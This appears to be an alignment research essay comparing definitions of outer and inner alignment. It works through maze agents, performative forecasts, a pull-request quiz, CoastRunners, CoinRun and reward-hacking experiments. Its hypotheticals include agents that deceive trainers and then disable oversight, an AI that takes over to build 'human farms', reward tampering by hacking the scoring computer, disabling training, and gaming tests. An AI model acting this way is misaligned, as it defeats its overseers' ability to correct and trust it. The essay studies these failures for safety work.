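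Once someone fixes a prior, the objective is well defined and we can ask whether it is outer aligned. Demski said that with the universal prior it may not be, because some of that prior's hypotheses are malign. Such an objective could be outer aligned only if it discouraged mesa-optimizers. It would then be outer aligned only if it was also inner aligned, so the two terms would no longer describe separate problems.

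The alternative, which Hubinger uses, is to average over the data that the model will meet in deployment. Demski agreed that prediction then looks outer aligned, at least in the sense of not being malign. But developers don't have those data when they train the model, so they instead minimize the loss on past data plus any penalties they add. If they could predict the future well enough, they could see which models would later turn against them and penalize those models heavily in training. On this view, the inner alignment problem is the prediction problem. The claim that prediction is outer aligned is then true but not very informative, because it assumes an ability to predict deployment data that nobody has.

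Finnveden had tried to specify a suitable distribution. He thought this was fairly easy for images that people label, because we can ask what the labeller would have said about a different image while keeping the rest of the world fixed. It is harder for a language model such as GPT-3. A prompt that starts "Hi I'm Lukas and" is evidence about who is writing, so the model has to infer what sort of world would contain that text. Finnveden proposed averaging over all the worlds that quantum chance could have produced since some past date, provided that researchers in them trained GPT-3 on the same data. He admitted that this was contrived, and Demski replied that it would require a solution to quantum gravity.

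### Right answers or low total loss

Even in a fixed deployment environment, if a predictor's answers affect what it is asked next, "optimal" can mean either giving the best answer to each question as it comes or having the lowest possible total loss over all of history. Finnveden illustrated the difference with a string of text that would drive GPT-3's researchers mad and make them hand the model control of the world. The string is a wrong answer to the current question, but a model in control could feed itself easy questions from then on, so the lowest total loss might well require printing it.

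As a smaller example, suppose a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong answer, X, has a loss of 1. The next ten questions are hard after a right answer, with an unavoidable loss of 0.5 each, and easy after X, with a loss of 0.1 each.

| Answer | Loss now | Loss on the next ten questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A model that answers each question as well as it can never chooses X, whereas a model with the lowest total loss does.

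Finnveden preferred the first meaning because he thought it matched what supervised learning selects for. Whenever the model answers X, gradient descent adjusts it away from X on that question, and the easy questions afterwards don't undo the adjustment. The commenter he was debating thought this was probably right for plain gradient descent, but wouldn't have been surprised if it was totally wrong. The commenter also warned that the result can reverse if developers run a second loop that tunes the training settings. For example, keeping the settings whose runs end with the lowest average loss favours runs in which the model has learned to answer X. Finnveden agreed that a robot trained by reinforcement learning, where rewards add up over time, would have a reason to control its future tasks.

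The same loss function can select for right answers when developers use only gradient descent, and for easy questions when they also tune the settings. We therefore have to look at the training process to decide which meaning of "optimal" applies, even though the definition was supposed to judge only the objective.

Finnveden also decided to ignore side channels, which are ways a model can affect the world other than through its normal output. The commenter had pointed out that a system may fail the definition once all its channels are included. Finnveden thought that if they were included, any model with a powerful side channel would fail, even if nothing gave it a reason to use that channel. The commenter also argued that "aligned" is the wrong word for a model that is safe only because it has no unsafe actions available. If an image classifier counts as aligned for that reason, so does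 one trained to label dogs as cats. Finnveden had some sympathy with this, but said he would call the mislabeling classifier aligned, just less useful.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it is about. Log loss, which developers use to train language models, is a common way to score forecasts. If the forecast probability is *p* and the event's real probability is *q*, the expected loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) is

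$$L(p, q) = -q \ln p - (1 - q)\ln(1 - p).$$

For a fixed *q*, the loss is lowest when *p* = *q*, so an honest forecaster does best. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Now suppose drivers react to forecasts of a petrol shortage. After a forecast of 60 per cent, some of them fill their tanks early, and the chance of a shortage becomes 60 per cent. After a forecast of 99 per cent, nearly all of them do, and the chance becomes 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected loss is 0.673 for the first and 0.056 for the second. The second forecaster's loss is lower because its forecast made the outcome easier to predict, even though it has no more information about petrol than the first.

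Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond to the forecast *p*, and the real probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

A forecast is accurate when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The expected log loss is 0.673 at 60 per cent and 0.325 at both 10 and 90, so it is the same for a bank that is probably safe as for one that probably collapses. The lowest expected loss, 0.252, comes from an inaccurate forecast of about 97 per cent, which makes the real probability of a run about 94 per cent.

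Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it lies at the extremes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that such rules can reward manipulating the world when forecasting yes-or-no events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives a grim version of the worry, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

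Not every training method looks for the lowest loss in this sense. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent and several similar procedures lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts, because each round treats the outcomes of earlier forecasts as given. These methods can still make a bank run likely. Suppose developers repeatedly retrain the model to report the run probability that its last forecast produced. Later forecasts drift down to 10 per cent if the first is 55 per cent, but up to 90 per cent if the first is 65 per cent. In the second case, the model becomes accurate, but a bank run is likely.

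Finnveden had excluded such cases from his argument, since a model might get the lowest loss by making predictions that lead people to make the world as predictable as possible. He suggested checking every combination of predictions when several are equally good. In the bank example, such a check would find that the optimal forecasts include 90 per cent if "optimal" means accurate, and that the optimal forecast is 97 per cent if it means having the lowest loss. Assuming that nobody wants a bank run, log loss is not outer aligned in this example under either meaning.

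Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid wave is above 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents the wave. A wave therefore follows every forecast of 50 per cent or less and no forecast above that. The forecast with the lowest log loss is 50 per cent, even though a wave is then certain.

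Boeken and colleagues' remedy starts with a separate forecast for each possible action, such as a wave without distancing and no wave with it. If the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the action, the right answer for each action no longer depends on the forecast. But ordinary scoring rules can still reward lies. Suppose a wave is certain without distancing and has a 50 per cent chance with it. Honest forecasts lead to distancing and an expected loss of 0.693. A forecaster could instead claim that a wave is certain with distancing and 99.9 per cent likely without it. Policymakers who want the lower risk then don't require distancing, so nobody tests the false claim about it. The wave comes, and the forecaster's loss is 0.001.

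Boeken and colleagues therefore also change the scoring. In one version, the forecaster's score depends partly on how well things turn out for the people who act on the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum game. These remedies change the objective or the questions, and none relies on collecting more data.

### Where more data helps

More data could make the newspaper's AI more dangerous, because it would learn more exactly how readers react. Checking its record wouldn't reveal the problem, since banks given a 90 per cent chance of a run would fail about 90 per cent of the time. More data has the opposite effect with the universal prior, because malign agents lose weight with every false prediction. A model with optimal loss on the deployment data makes no avoidable false predictions.

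A commenter on *Formal inner alignment prospectus* argued that both problems show a failure to specify what people want, and that the malign agents are only a symptom. This argument fits self-fulfilling forecasts, where optimizing the loss better makes the problem worse. It fits the universal prior only if developers adopt that prior as their standard of correct prediction. If the standard is the data in deployment, the malign agents are a fault in learning.

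But Demski pointed out in a comment on Finnveden's post that if "optimal" means optimal at deployment time, the incentive to influence events is part of the definition, even for a model that has stopped learning. Hubinger's limit therefore removes the malign prior but introduces self-fulfilling forecasts. Demski thought Finnveden's quantum distribution would probably introduce them too, because it is accurate enough to include people's reactions. The only standard he considered feasible was how humans would generalize from the training data, since humans could notice the self-fulfilling loop and refuse to take part in it.

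## How the definitions classify the same failures

A single maze task can show where Hubinger's and Wentworth's definitions disagree, if we score each kind of agent that training might produce. In training, every maze has one door, which is red and is the exit. After deployment, half the mazes are like this, and the other half have a blue exit and a red door that leads nowhere. An episode ends when the agent reaches any door or runs out of time. The agent earns 1 if the door was the exit and 0 otherwise. The designers want the agent to leave the maze without interfering with their ability to watch and correct it.

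| Agent | Policy | Training reward | Deployment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit-seeker | Seeks the exit | 1 | 1 |
| Red-seeker | Seeks the red door | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deceptive agent | Seeks the exit in training, disables oversight once deployed | 1 | 0 |
| Half-trained agent | Seeks the exit but gives up in a tenth of mazes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The red-seeker averages 0.5 after deployment because it walks into the decoy in half the mazes. The deceptive agent averages 0 because it spends its episodes on the oversight system and never reaches a door.

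Hubinger's definition depends on the deployment rewards. Only the exit-seeker gets the top score in deployment, and it is aligned, so the reward is outer aligned. Pooling the training and deployment mazes doesn't change this result. If training mazes are a share *w* of the pool, the red-seeker averages 0.5 + 0.5*w* and the deceptive agent averages *w*. Both averages are below 1 unless the pool contains no deployment mazes.

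Wentworth's definition depends on the training rewards. Three agents tie with a reward of 1, and two of them behave badly once deployed. The training setup is not outer aligned, because even one such agent would rule that out.

To classify a particular failure, we also need to know which agent training produced. Hubinger would not blame the objective for any of the bad agents. In the terms of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, the red-seeker lacks *objective robustness*, because the goal its behaviour suggests no longer fits the reward in the new mazes. The half-trained agent has a suitable goal but sometimes fails to achieve it. Wentworth would call the red-seeker an outer alignment failure, for the same reason he gave for birth control. He would attribute the half-trained agent's lapses to imperfect optimization, since a better-scoring policy was available.

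Training for longer could be a mistake here, even though it seems to follow from that last diagnosis. A perfect optimizer might return any of the three agents that score 1. If each is equally likely, the expected deployment reward is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5, well below the 0.9 that the half-trained agent already earns. The developers should change the mazes before they train for longer.

### A different reward and the same model

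Now suppose that the agent earns 1 for touching a red door, whether or not it is the exit. In training, every door is both red and the exit, so each episode earns exactly what it earned before. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, τ for the agent's path through a maze and *r* for the reward. Training applies some update rule *g*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g\big(\theta_t, \tau_t, r(\tau_t)\big).$$

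If two runs start from the same parameters and make the same random choices, they follow the same first path. The two rewards agree on that path, so the first update is the same. The same holds for every later update, so the trained networks are identical.

Under Hubinger's definition, the verdict nevertheless reverses. In deployment, the red-seeker now earns 1, the exit-seeker 0.5, the half-trained agent 0.45 and the deceptive agent 0. The best policy walks into a decoy in half the mazes, so the objective is not outer aligned. Wentworth's verdict stays the same because the training rewards are unchanged. In the comments on *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Shimi called the red-door reward an outer alignment failure and said that the exit reward was outer aligned but could still produce an agent that goes for red things.

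In a later discussion, a commenter objected that it is silly to classify a model's failures by a reward nobody gave during training, because that reward had no effect on the model. I think the commenter is right about what caused the failures, but Hubinger's classification can still help predict what happens if developers change the data.

Suppose a tenth of the training mazes have a blue exit and a red decoy. Under the exit reward, the exit-seeker still earns 1 on average in training, while the red-seeker drops to 0.9. Under the red-door reward, the scores are reversed. Adding more varied mazes therefore pushes training towards the intended exit-seeker under the exit reward, but towards the red-seeker under the red-door reward.

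Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of cases (n = 102, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). They call this a failure only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success, and the training rewards do not favour either reading.

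### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and Wentworth classify deceptive alignment in opposite ways. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Hubinger wrote that under his own definition deception is always an inner alignment failure, because a deceptive model "has to defect on some data point". Wentworth argues in the post that, given perfect optimization, deception is always an outer alignment failure.

Hubinger's argument, spelled out, has three steps:

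1. A deceptive model misbehaves on at least one input that it meets.
2. On that input, it scores worse than some other available model.
3. An optimal model, in his sense, scores as well as possible on every input.

It follows that no deceptive model is optimal, so a deceptive model can never be the example that makes an objective fail his test.

Hubinger left the second step unstated, and it can be false. A fifth agent could seek the exit in training and, once deployed, disable oversight before walking to the exit. It would earn 1 in every maze, because the reward depends only on the door it reaches. It would tie with the exit-seeker, so the reward is not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition. The reward met that definition earlier only because this agent wasn't on the list. His conclusion holds for objectives that penalize whatever the model does when it defects, but the maze reward doesn't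 penalize disabling oversight.

Hubinger counts every side effect as part of the model's output, so an objective can penalize disabling oversight, though it won't necessarily do so.

The first step can also fail if only the inputs the model actually receives count and the model would misbehave only when given an opportunity that never comes.

Wentworth applied his general argument about perfect optimization. If no model scored higher in training than the deceptive one, then a top-scoring model behaves badly in deployment, so the setup is not outer aligned. This argument is valid regardless of how the reward function would have scored the bad behaviour. The fifth agent is an outer alignment failure in the same way as the original deceptive one.

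The condition about perfect optimization can change the classification, however. Suppose the deceptive agent keeps stopping to check whether it is still in training, so it runs out of time in one maze in fifty and scores 0.98. Wentworth would then attribute the failure to the search, because a perfect optimizer would have replaced this agent with the exit-seeker.

He also wanted to "throw away the idea that deceptive alignment is mainly about the inner optimizer", since the same imperfections allow bad models that aren't optimizers to survive training. The red-seeker, which may be only a reflex, survives just as the deceptive agent does, but it is easier to remove. If a tenth of the training mazes have blue exits, the red-seeker's score falls to 0.9, while the deceptive agent goes to the blue exits too and still scores 1. To lower the deceptive agent's score, developers would need training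 mazes that it couldn't distinguish from real ones.

### The pull-request quiz

In 2022, Shah gave a group of at least ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. People describe what they want, the system writes the code, and human programmers check whether it is useful. If it is, they merge it and the system earns a reward. The programmers judge correctly throughout training.

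In the first scenario, the deployed system builds "human farms", where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario has the same outcome, but the system had noticed it was in training. It wrote useful code to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. Shah pointed out that these answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is just the first with more information. Anyone who is sure that the second is inner should call the first either inner or ambiguous.

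Shah considered several explanations for the answers he got. People may say "outer" when a description mentions only the training process, and "inner" when it mentions the model's thinking. This fits the answers, but the distinction is a poor way to classify failures, since most involve both a training process that produces a bad model and a model whose thinking leads to disaster. Alternatively, people may reserve "inner" for deliberate deception. This fits less well, because the first scenario leaves open whether the system was deceptive, so they would have called it ambiguous.

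Alternatively, the researchers may have assumed Shah had told them everything relevant, and so concluded that the first system was not deceptive. Shah found this explanation plausible but bet against it. Nobody understands how AI systems reason internally, so it is normal to describe what a system does without saying why.

Finally, the researchers may have thought the second story was an unlikely explanation of the first. Someone who gives it a probability *s*, and is certain that it would be inner misalignment, can give "outer" a probability of at most 1 − *s* in the first scenario. If *s* is 10 per cent, "90 per cent outer" is a consistent answer, and "outer" is a fair summary of it. Shah doubted that people had reasoned this way, because he expected most to find the second story reasonably likely. One commenter said they had reasoned more or less this way, though they also found the first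 scenario ambiguous.

The quiz was informal, and Shah did not give exact counts. He also noted that people quickly changed their minds when they thought further, and he was less confident that researchers would be confused if they had more time. The quiz is still decent evidence that specialists were applying these words intuitively.

We can't classify this failure under either definition without a missing detail. For Hubinger's, that detail is what the objective was. If it was the code's usefulness, the farms score badly and the objective isn't at fault. If it was whether a person clicks "merge", the farms score extremely well and the objective is at fault. Both objectives give the same rewards in training, as with the exit and the red door. One commenter favoured the second reading, in which the score is whatever results from the physical process of people clicking buttons.

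Under Wentworth's definition, the classification depends on whether any available model would have received more reward in training. If none would, both scenarios are outer alignment failures. The system's secret plan changed many of the researchers' answers, but it doesn't affect the classification under either definition. On the "merge" reading, the second scenario is another exception to Hubinger's claim about deception, because the deceptive system gains reward when it defects.

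### CoastRunners and CoinRun

Shah thought some failures were easy to classify, and gave two video games as examples. In CoastRunners, players race boats but score points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average scored 20 per cent more than human players.

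Nothing changed between training and use here, so the two definitions agree. Clark and Amodei report that the agent scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. No policy that simply races can therefore be optimal, even if the lagoon strategy isn't the best possible, so the objective fails. The setup fails Wentworth's test for the same reason.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the agent earns the change in some measure of progress Φ as it moves from one state to the next. Ignoring discounting, a lap that starts and ends in the same state then earns

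$$\sum_{i} \big[\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = 0,$$

because whatever the boat gains on the way out it loses on the way back. The targets in CoastRunners paid out on every lap.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against a wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still skilfully dodging the obstacles.

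"Ignored" is slightly too strong, because the trained agents ran into the coin a little more often than an agent that couldn't see it would by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent was heading for. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and the coin's presence made no significant difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. This makes it hard to compare the reward with a single goal inside the model, but both definitions of outer alignment avoid the problem because they compare only scores and behaviour.

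Shah called CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization, which one could call inner misalignment. The objective is also fine under Hubinger's definition, because the best policy in the test levels collects the coin. But under Wentworth's definition, CoinRun is an outer alignment failure. Running right earned as much in training as seeking the coin, so even a perfect optimizer could have returned an agent that runs right. (The real agents sometimes died in training and so weren't strictly optimal, but those deaths don't explain why they missed the coin.) CoinRun is therefore a clear case of goal misgeneralization only if one judges the reward separately from the levels.

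When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much better at going for it. Suppose an agent that runs right hits a randomly placed coin half the time. Ignoring deaths, it misses the coin in 1 per cent of training levels, so its average reward is 9.9 instead of 10. A perfect optimizer would not produce this agent, and in this experiment gradient descent mostly didn't either.

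*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a replication with a different change. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Although this training produced a good agent, the setup still fails Wentworth's definition if we allow every possible policy, because an agent that collects coins in the last fifth and runs past all others would also have been optimal in training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another success, with an agent that kept learning in the test levels without receiving any reward information there. These experiments all used small networks playing simple games, and they show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are in larger systems.

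### Reward tampering

An agent tampers with its reward if it changes the recorded score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose an agent can break into the computer that stores the maze rewards and record 1,000 for every episode. Hubinger counts such hacks as part of the reward's specification, so the best policy is to break in, and the reward for reaching exits is not outer aligned. If the reward is defined only by the mathematical rule, an agent that breaks in without reaching an exit earns 0, so breaking in isn't optimal.

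In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo puts tampering in a separate category, "tampering failures". He first classifies a competent but undesirable policy by how the original reward function scores it in the new environment. The failure is outer if the reward is high and inner if it is low. A policy that hacks the computer to raise its recorded reward fits neither category clearly, because its reward is high according to the computer but low according to the rule for calculating it. Calling the failure outer would imply that the designers rewarded the wrong thing, when their only mistake may have been a bad password. Calling it inner would imply that the agent's goal differs from what training scored, but an agent that wants a high number in memory may have exactly the goal that training scored.

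Ngo didn't expect tampering to be a major reason why agents acquire bad goals. He argued that tampering is complicated enough that an agent would try it only if the agent was already misaligned. This is persuasive for a well-protected machine, but on one that is very easy to hack, an agent might stumble on tampering during training, and the reward would then reinforce it. Ngo made an exception for agents that learn to manipulate their human supervisors during training, but he thought this was similar enough to other misbehaviour for the usual two categories to cover it.

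Under Wentworth's definition, the setup fails whether tampering becomes possible during training or only after deployment. If agents can break into the computer during training, one that does so gets the highest training score. An agent that never discovers the trick and keeps leaving mazes is suboptimal, so its good behaviour results from imperfect optimization. If the computer is vulnerable only after deployment, an agent that seeks exits in training and breaks in later ties for the top training score.

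### The verdicts compared

In the following table, the process-level column assumes that the trained model has the best possible training score unless otherwise stated. The last column uses a third definition, under which a failure is outer only if some of the feedback actually given in training rewarded bad outputs or failed to reward good ones.

| Case | Objective-level | Process-level | Feedback-based |
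|---|---|---|---|
| Red-seeker, reward for the exit | Not outer | Outer | Not outer |
| Red-seeker, reward for a red door | Outer | Outer | Not outer |
| Half-trained agent that gives up | Not outer | Imperfect optimization | Not outer |
| Deceptive agent that loses reward when it defects | Not outer | Outer | Not outer |
| Deceptive agent that disables oversight and still reaches the exit | Outer | Outer | Not outer |
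| Pull requests, objective is useful code | Not outer | Outer | Not outer |
| Pull requests, objective is a click on "merge" | Outer | Outer | Not outer |
| CoastRunners | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| CoinRun | Not outer | Outer | Not outer |
| Tampering during training | Outer, if hacks are part of the objective | Outer | Outer |
| Tampering only after deployment | Outer, if hacks are part of the objective | Outer | Not outer |

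## Definitions based on the feedback given in training

Shah, who ran the pull-request quiz, also described the definition used in the last column of the table. He first checks the feedback, meaning the rewards or labels given for the model's outputs in training. If that feedback was bad, the failure is one of outer alignment. If it was good but the model behaved badly because it generalized poorly, the failure is one of inner alignment. It doesn't matter how the reward function would have scored a blue door, because no maze in training contained one.

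An advantage of this definition is that each diagnosis suggests a repair. Developers can improve bad feedback, or, if the feedback was good but the model still fails, vary the training data or change the architecture. Hubinger's definition can suggest a repair that has no effect, because correcting a reward only on inputs that training never includes produces exactly the same model. Shah had doubts about the feedback-based definition too, mainly because people can disagree about what good feedback is.

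### What counts as good feedback

In the simpler version of the definition, good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones. The programmers in the quiz approved only useful code, so both of Shah's scenarios are inner alignment failures. In a stricter version, good feedback rewards a good output only if the system chose it for the right reasons. Under this version, the system that wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust received bad feedback every time they merged its work, so its takeover is an outer alignment failure. The other scenario doesn't specify the system's motives, so its classification becomes ambiguous.

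The stricter version also reclassifies failures that involve no deception. The red-seeker reached exits because they were red, and the CoinRun agent got coins by running to the end wall. If these count as wrong reasons, the rewards were bad feedback and both are outer alignment failures, as they are under Wentworth's definition. Inner alignment would then cover little more than models whose good reasons lead to bad behavior in new situations.

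Even the simpler version, which avoids hypothetical inputs, requires some guesswork about hypothetical outputs. Suppose someone asks for a feature that would open a security hole, and the system builds it and is rewarded. Shah thought that to decide whether this feedback was good, we would need to know what reward the system would have received for leaving the feature out.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, keeps the simpler version and limits it to rewards that depend only on external behaviour. In his terms, outer alignment fails when the AI is rewarded for doing the wrong thing or punished for doing the right thing. Inner alignment fails when the AI does the right thing for the wrong reasons and gets rewarded, or does the wrong thing for the right reasons and gets punished. He classified both quiz scenarios as inner alignment failures, because nobody can point to a moment in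 training when the system was rewarded for acting against the programmers' wishes.

Byrnes had in mind an agent that chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value. The agent doesn't consult the reward function when it plans. Suppose the function would give −1,000 for disabling the oversight system, but the agent never tried this in training. Its learned estimate for that plan could be anything, even if every reward it received was correct. Byrnes therefore rejected the suggestion that a perfect reward function would make inner alignment unnecessary.

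He also thought that training on external behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan. Once the feedback depends on what the AI is thinking, he said, "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful. Shah disagreed, arguing that developers could still define good feedback as feedback that encourages the right action for the right reasons. He was more worried about mixed cases, in which a few rewards were wrong and the model also generalized badly. Nobody has said how many rewards must be wrong for such a failure to count as outer.

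Another commenter thought that "the right thing for the wrong reasons" covers too much, although people tend to think of deception. For example, an AI that earns a reward whenever a person presses a button might come to value the button press, the person's approval or the work itself, all of which fit the same rewards in training. The commenter doubted that matching the true reward has any definite meaning outside the training distribution, and Byrnes agreed that the reward signal is ambiguous in this way.

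### Rewards that nobody gave

The main argument for looking only at the feedback is that rewards never given in training can't affect what the agent learns. The exit reward and the red-door reward produced identical maze agents because they differed only on events that never occurred in training. The reward that the agent would have received in a building with blue doors therefore can't have caused it to fail there.

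Shah's own objection was that developers often don't know what such rewards would have been. A commenter replied that developers often do know, because they can run the reward function on the new input or ask the people who label the data. The commenter relied instead on the causal argument, which Shah accepted as another good reason for scepticism.

The argument also applies to outputs that the model never tried. If the pull-request system never left out a risky feature, the reward for doing so had no effect on it either. Yet Shah thought we need this sort of reward to judge the feedback. A strictly causal definition could compare an output only with others that the model tried.

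The usual reply is that the objective still matters because training may continue. For instance, the two maze rewards lead to different agents once developers add more varied mazes.

The feedback-based definition can accommodate this if we judge each failure by the feedback the model had received before it happened. Shah suggested choosing a point in time and treating everything the model learned from before that point as training and everything after it as deployment. When the robot whose reward function gives +100 for walking on lava first steps on lava, it has never received that reward, so the accident is an inner alignment failure. If it survives, learns from the 100 points and goes looking for more lava, the next accident is an outer alignment failure. Although the reward function is the same throughout, the +100 caused only the second accident.

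This dating also addresses an objection that the two categories are incomplete. A commenter imagined a superintelligence that receives good feedback, with no distribution shift, and causes a catastrophe during training. Shah would draw the dividing line when it starts to carry out its plan. The commenter pointed out that every later input might be identical to an earlier one, so the failure might not be a failure of generalization. Shah conceded that the name would then be misleading, but he didn't expect this to happen.

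The causal argument therefore shows why the current model behaves as it does, but not what developers should check before training it further. If the reward is a computer program, they can test it on situations involving lava and find the fault before any robot goes there. This is harder with human feedback, because people may not know how they would judge a situation until they see it. Hubinger's definition is useful for this kind of checking, while a definition based on past feedback gives no warning of such faults.

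### How far the rewards would have to change

Ngo also wanted to classify failures by their causes. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, he calls a failure outer if incorrect training rewards were its main cause and inner if inductive biases were. He admits that this is only a rough division, since both contribute to everything a model does. To make it more precise, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. One way to write this is

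$$D(r) = \min_{r'} \big\{ d(r, r') : \text{training on } r' \text{ gives a competent, well-behaved model} \big\},$$

where *d* measures the difference between two sets of training rewards. (The word "competent" is needed because a model that earns no reward for anything learns nothing, and so does little harm.)

Suppose a system has written 10,000 pull requests, and reviewers wrongly approved 12 that switched off failing tests. If the system now switches off tests everywhere, and correcting those 12 rewards would have prevented this, then *D* is small and this is an outer alignment failure. By contrast, in mazes where every exit is red, a system that seeks exits and a system that seeks red things behave the same way. Changing the rewards for behaviour cannot favour one over the other, so the system that seeks red things is an inner alignment failure.

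The answer depends on how we measure the change. In CoastRunners, every point for circling the lagoon was a mistake, so a count of wrong rewards would be huge. But a programmer could have corrected all of them by rewriting one scoring rule. In Ngo's clearest example of an outer failure, a few easily corrected data points had a big effect, which suggests that *d* should measure how much effort it takes to correct the feedback.

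Counting wrong examples can also mislead because their effect isn't proportional to their number, and removing most of them may help very little. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked it general questions and told it to write each answer as a Python string. The share of misaligned answers was 25.0 per cent when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training data, and still 22.3 per cent when it made up 20 per cent. Without the formatting instruction, the share was below 0.4 per cent for both mixtures.

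Ngo's boundary between inner and outer failures also moves as training methods improve. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activations as well as its actions, they may be able to penalize a deceptive agent directly. Failures that they could not previously have prevented by changing the reward would then count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

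Ngo then extends the idea to systems that keep learning during deployment, which he expects highly capable systems to do. In one possible future, such a system's goals change easily, so when developers notice misbehaviour and penalize it, it stops. If a bad outcome happens anyway, better rewards during deployment would have prevented it, and he calls this an *online outer alignment failure*. In another possible future, the goals resist change. A system punished for some action may learn only that people tend to catch that kind of action, and still aim to misbehave when they can't catch it. The rewards given during deployment are then not the main cause, and the explanation has to come from earlier rewards or inductive biases.

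Ngo doesn't think we need to decide whether 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates count as an easy change. If we want a boundary, he suggests taking it from Christiano's low-stakes setting, in which no small number of decisions can do serious harm. An online failure is then outer if better feedback could have changed the system's goals before the catastrophe. For example, suppose a system is slowly misdirecting a company's money, is updated after every decision, and would take 1,000 updates to correct. If it would take 50,000 decisions to ruin the company, the failure is outer, because better feedback could have corrected the system in time. The failure would not be outer if the system could disable its own training process within five decisions, since that is too few updates to correct it.

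With this boundary, the classification depends on safeguards outside the model. A lock on the training process could turn an inner failure into an outer one without changing the model or its rewards. Ngo finds this a useful reminder that the standard for solving alignment depends on the other defences in place. But he expects the version based on how easily goals change to be easier to use in most cases, because it doesn't require predicting the AI's effects on the world. Shah thought the low-stakes idea couldn't classify any real failures, since he considers the real world always high-stakes.

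### Correct answers that taught cheating

Several recent experiments changed what a model learned without changing the labels or the reward rule. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to cheat without rewarding it for cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with tests for the solution, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to include a special case for the wrong one, and they counted any such special case as a hack.

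They first generated solutions with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. The model hacked 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, partly by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with either the prompt that encouraged hacking or a neutral one.

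On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the original prompt hacked less than before. The model trained with the neutral prompt hacked significantly more, although every final answer in its training data was honest. Among other models trained on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. But in every model, the neutral prompt led to more hacking than the original prompt.

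Azarbal and colleagues attribute the effect to the reasoning that came before the answers. In one example, a test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case for such tests, then wrote a correct program. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned test cases, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass the tests. With the neutral prompt, the model learned to think this way without being told to.

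This failure is inner if good feedback only has to reward good answers, but outer if it must also reward the right reasons, because some of the labels were then bad. If the failure is inner, it still isn't an ordinary case of distribution shift, because the new problems came from the same source as the training problems. However, the model was trained to reproduce the written reasoning along with the program, so the reasoning was part of the output. Even someone who judges only external behaviour could therefore say that the labels were perfect only for the final answers.

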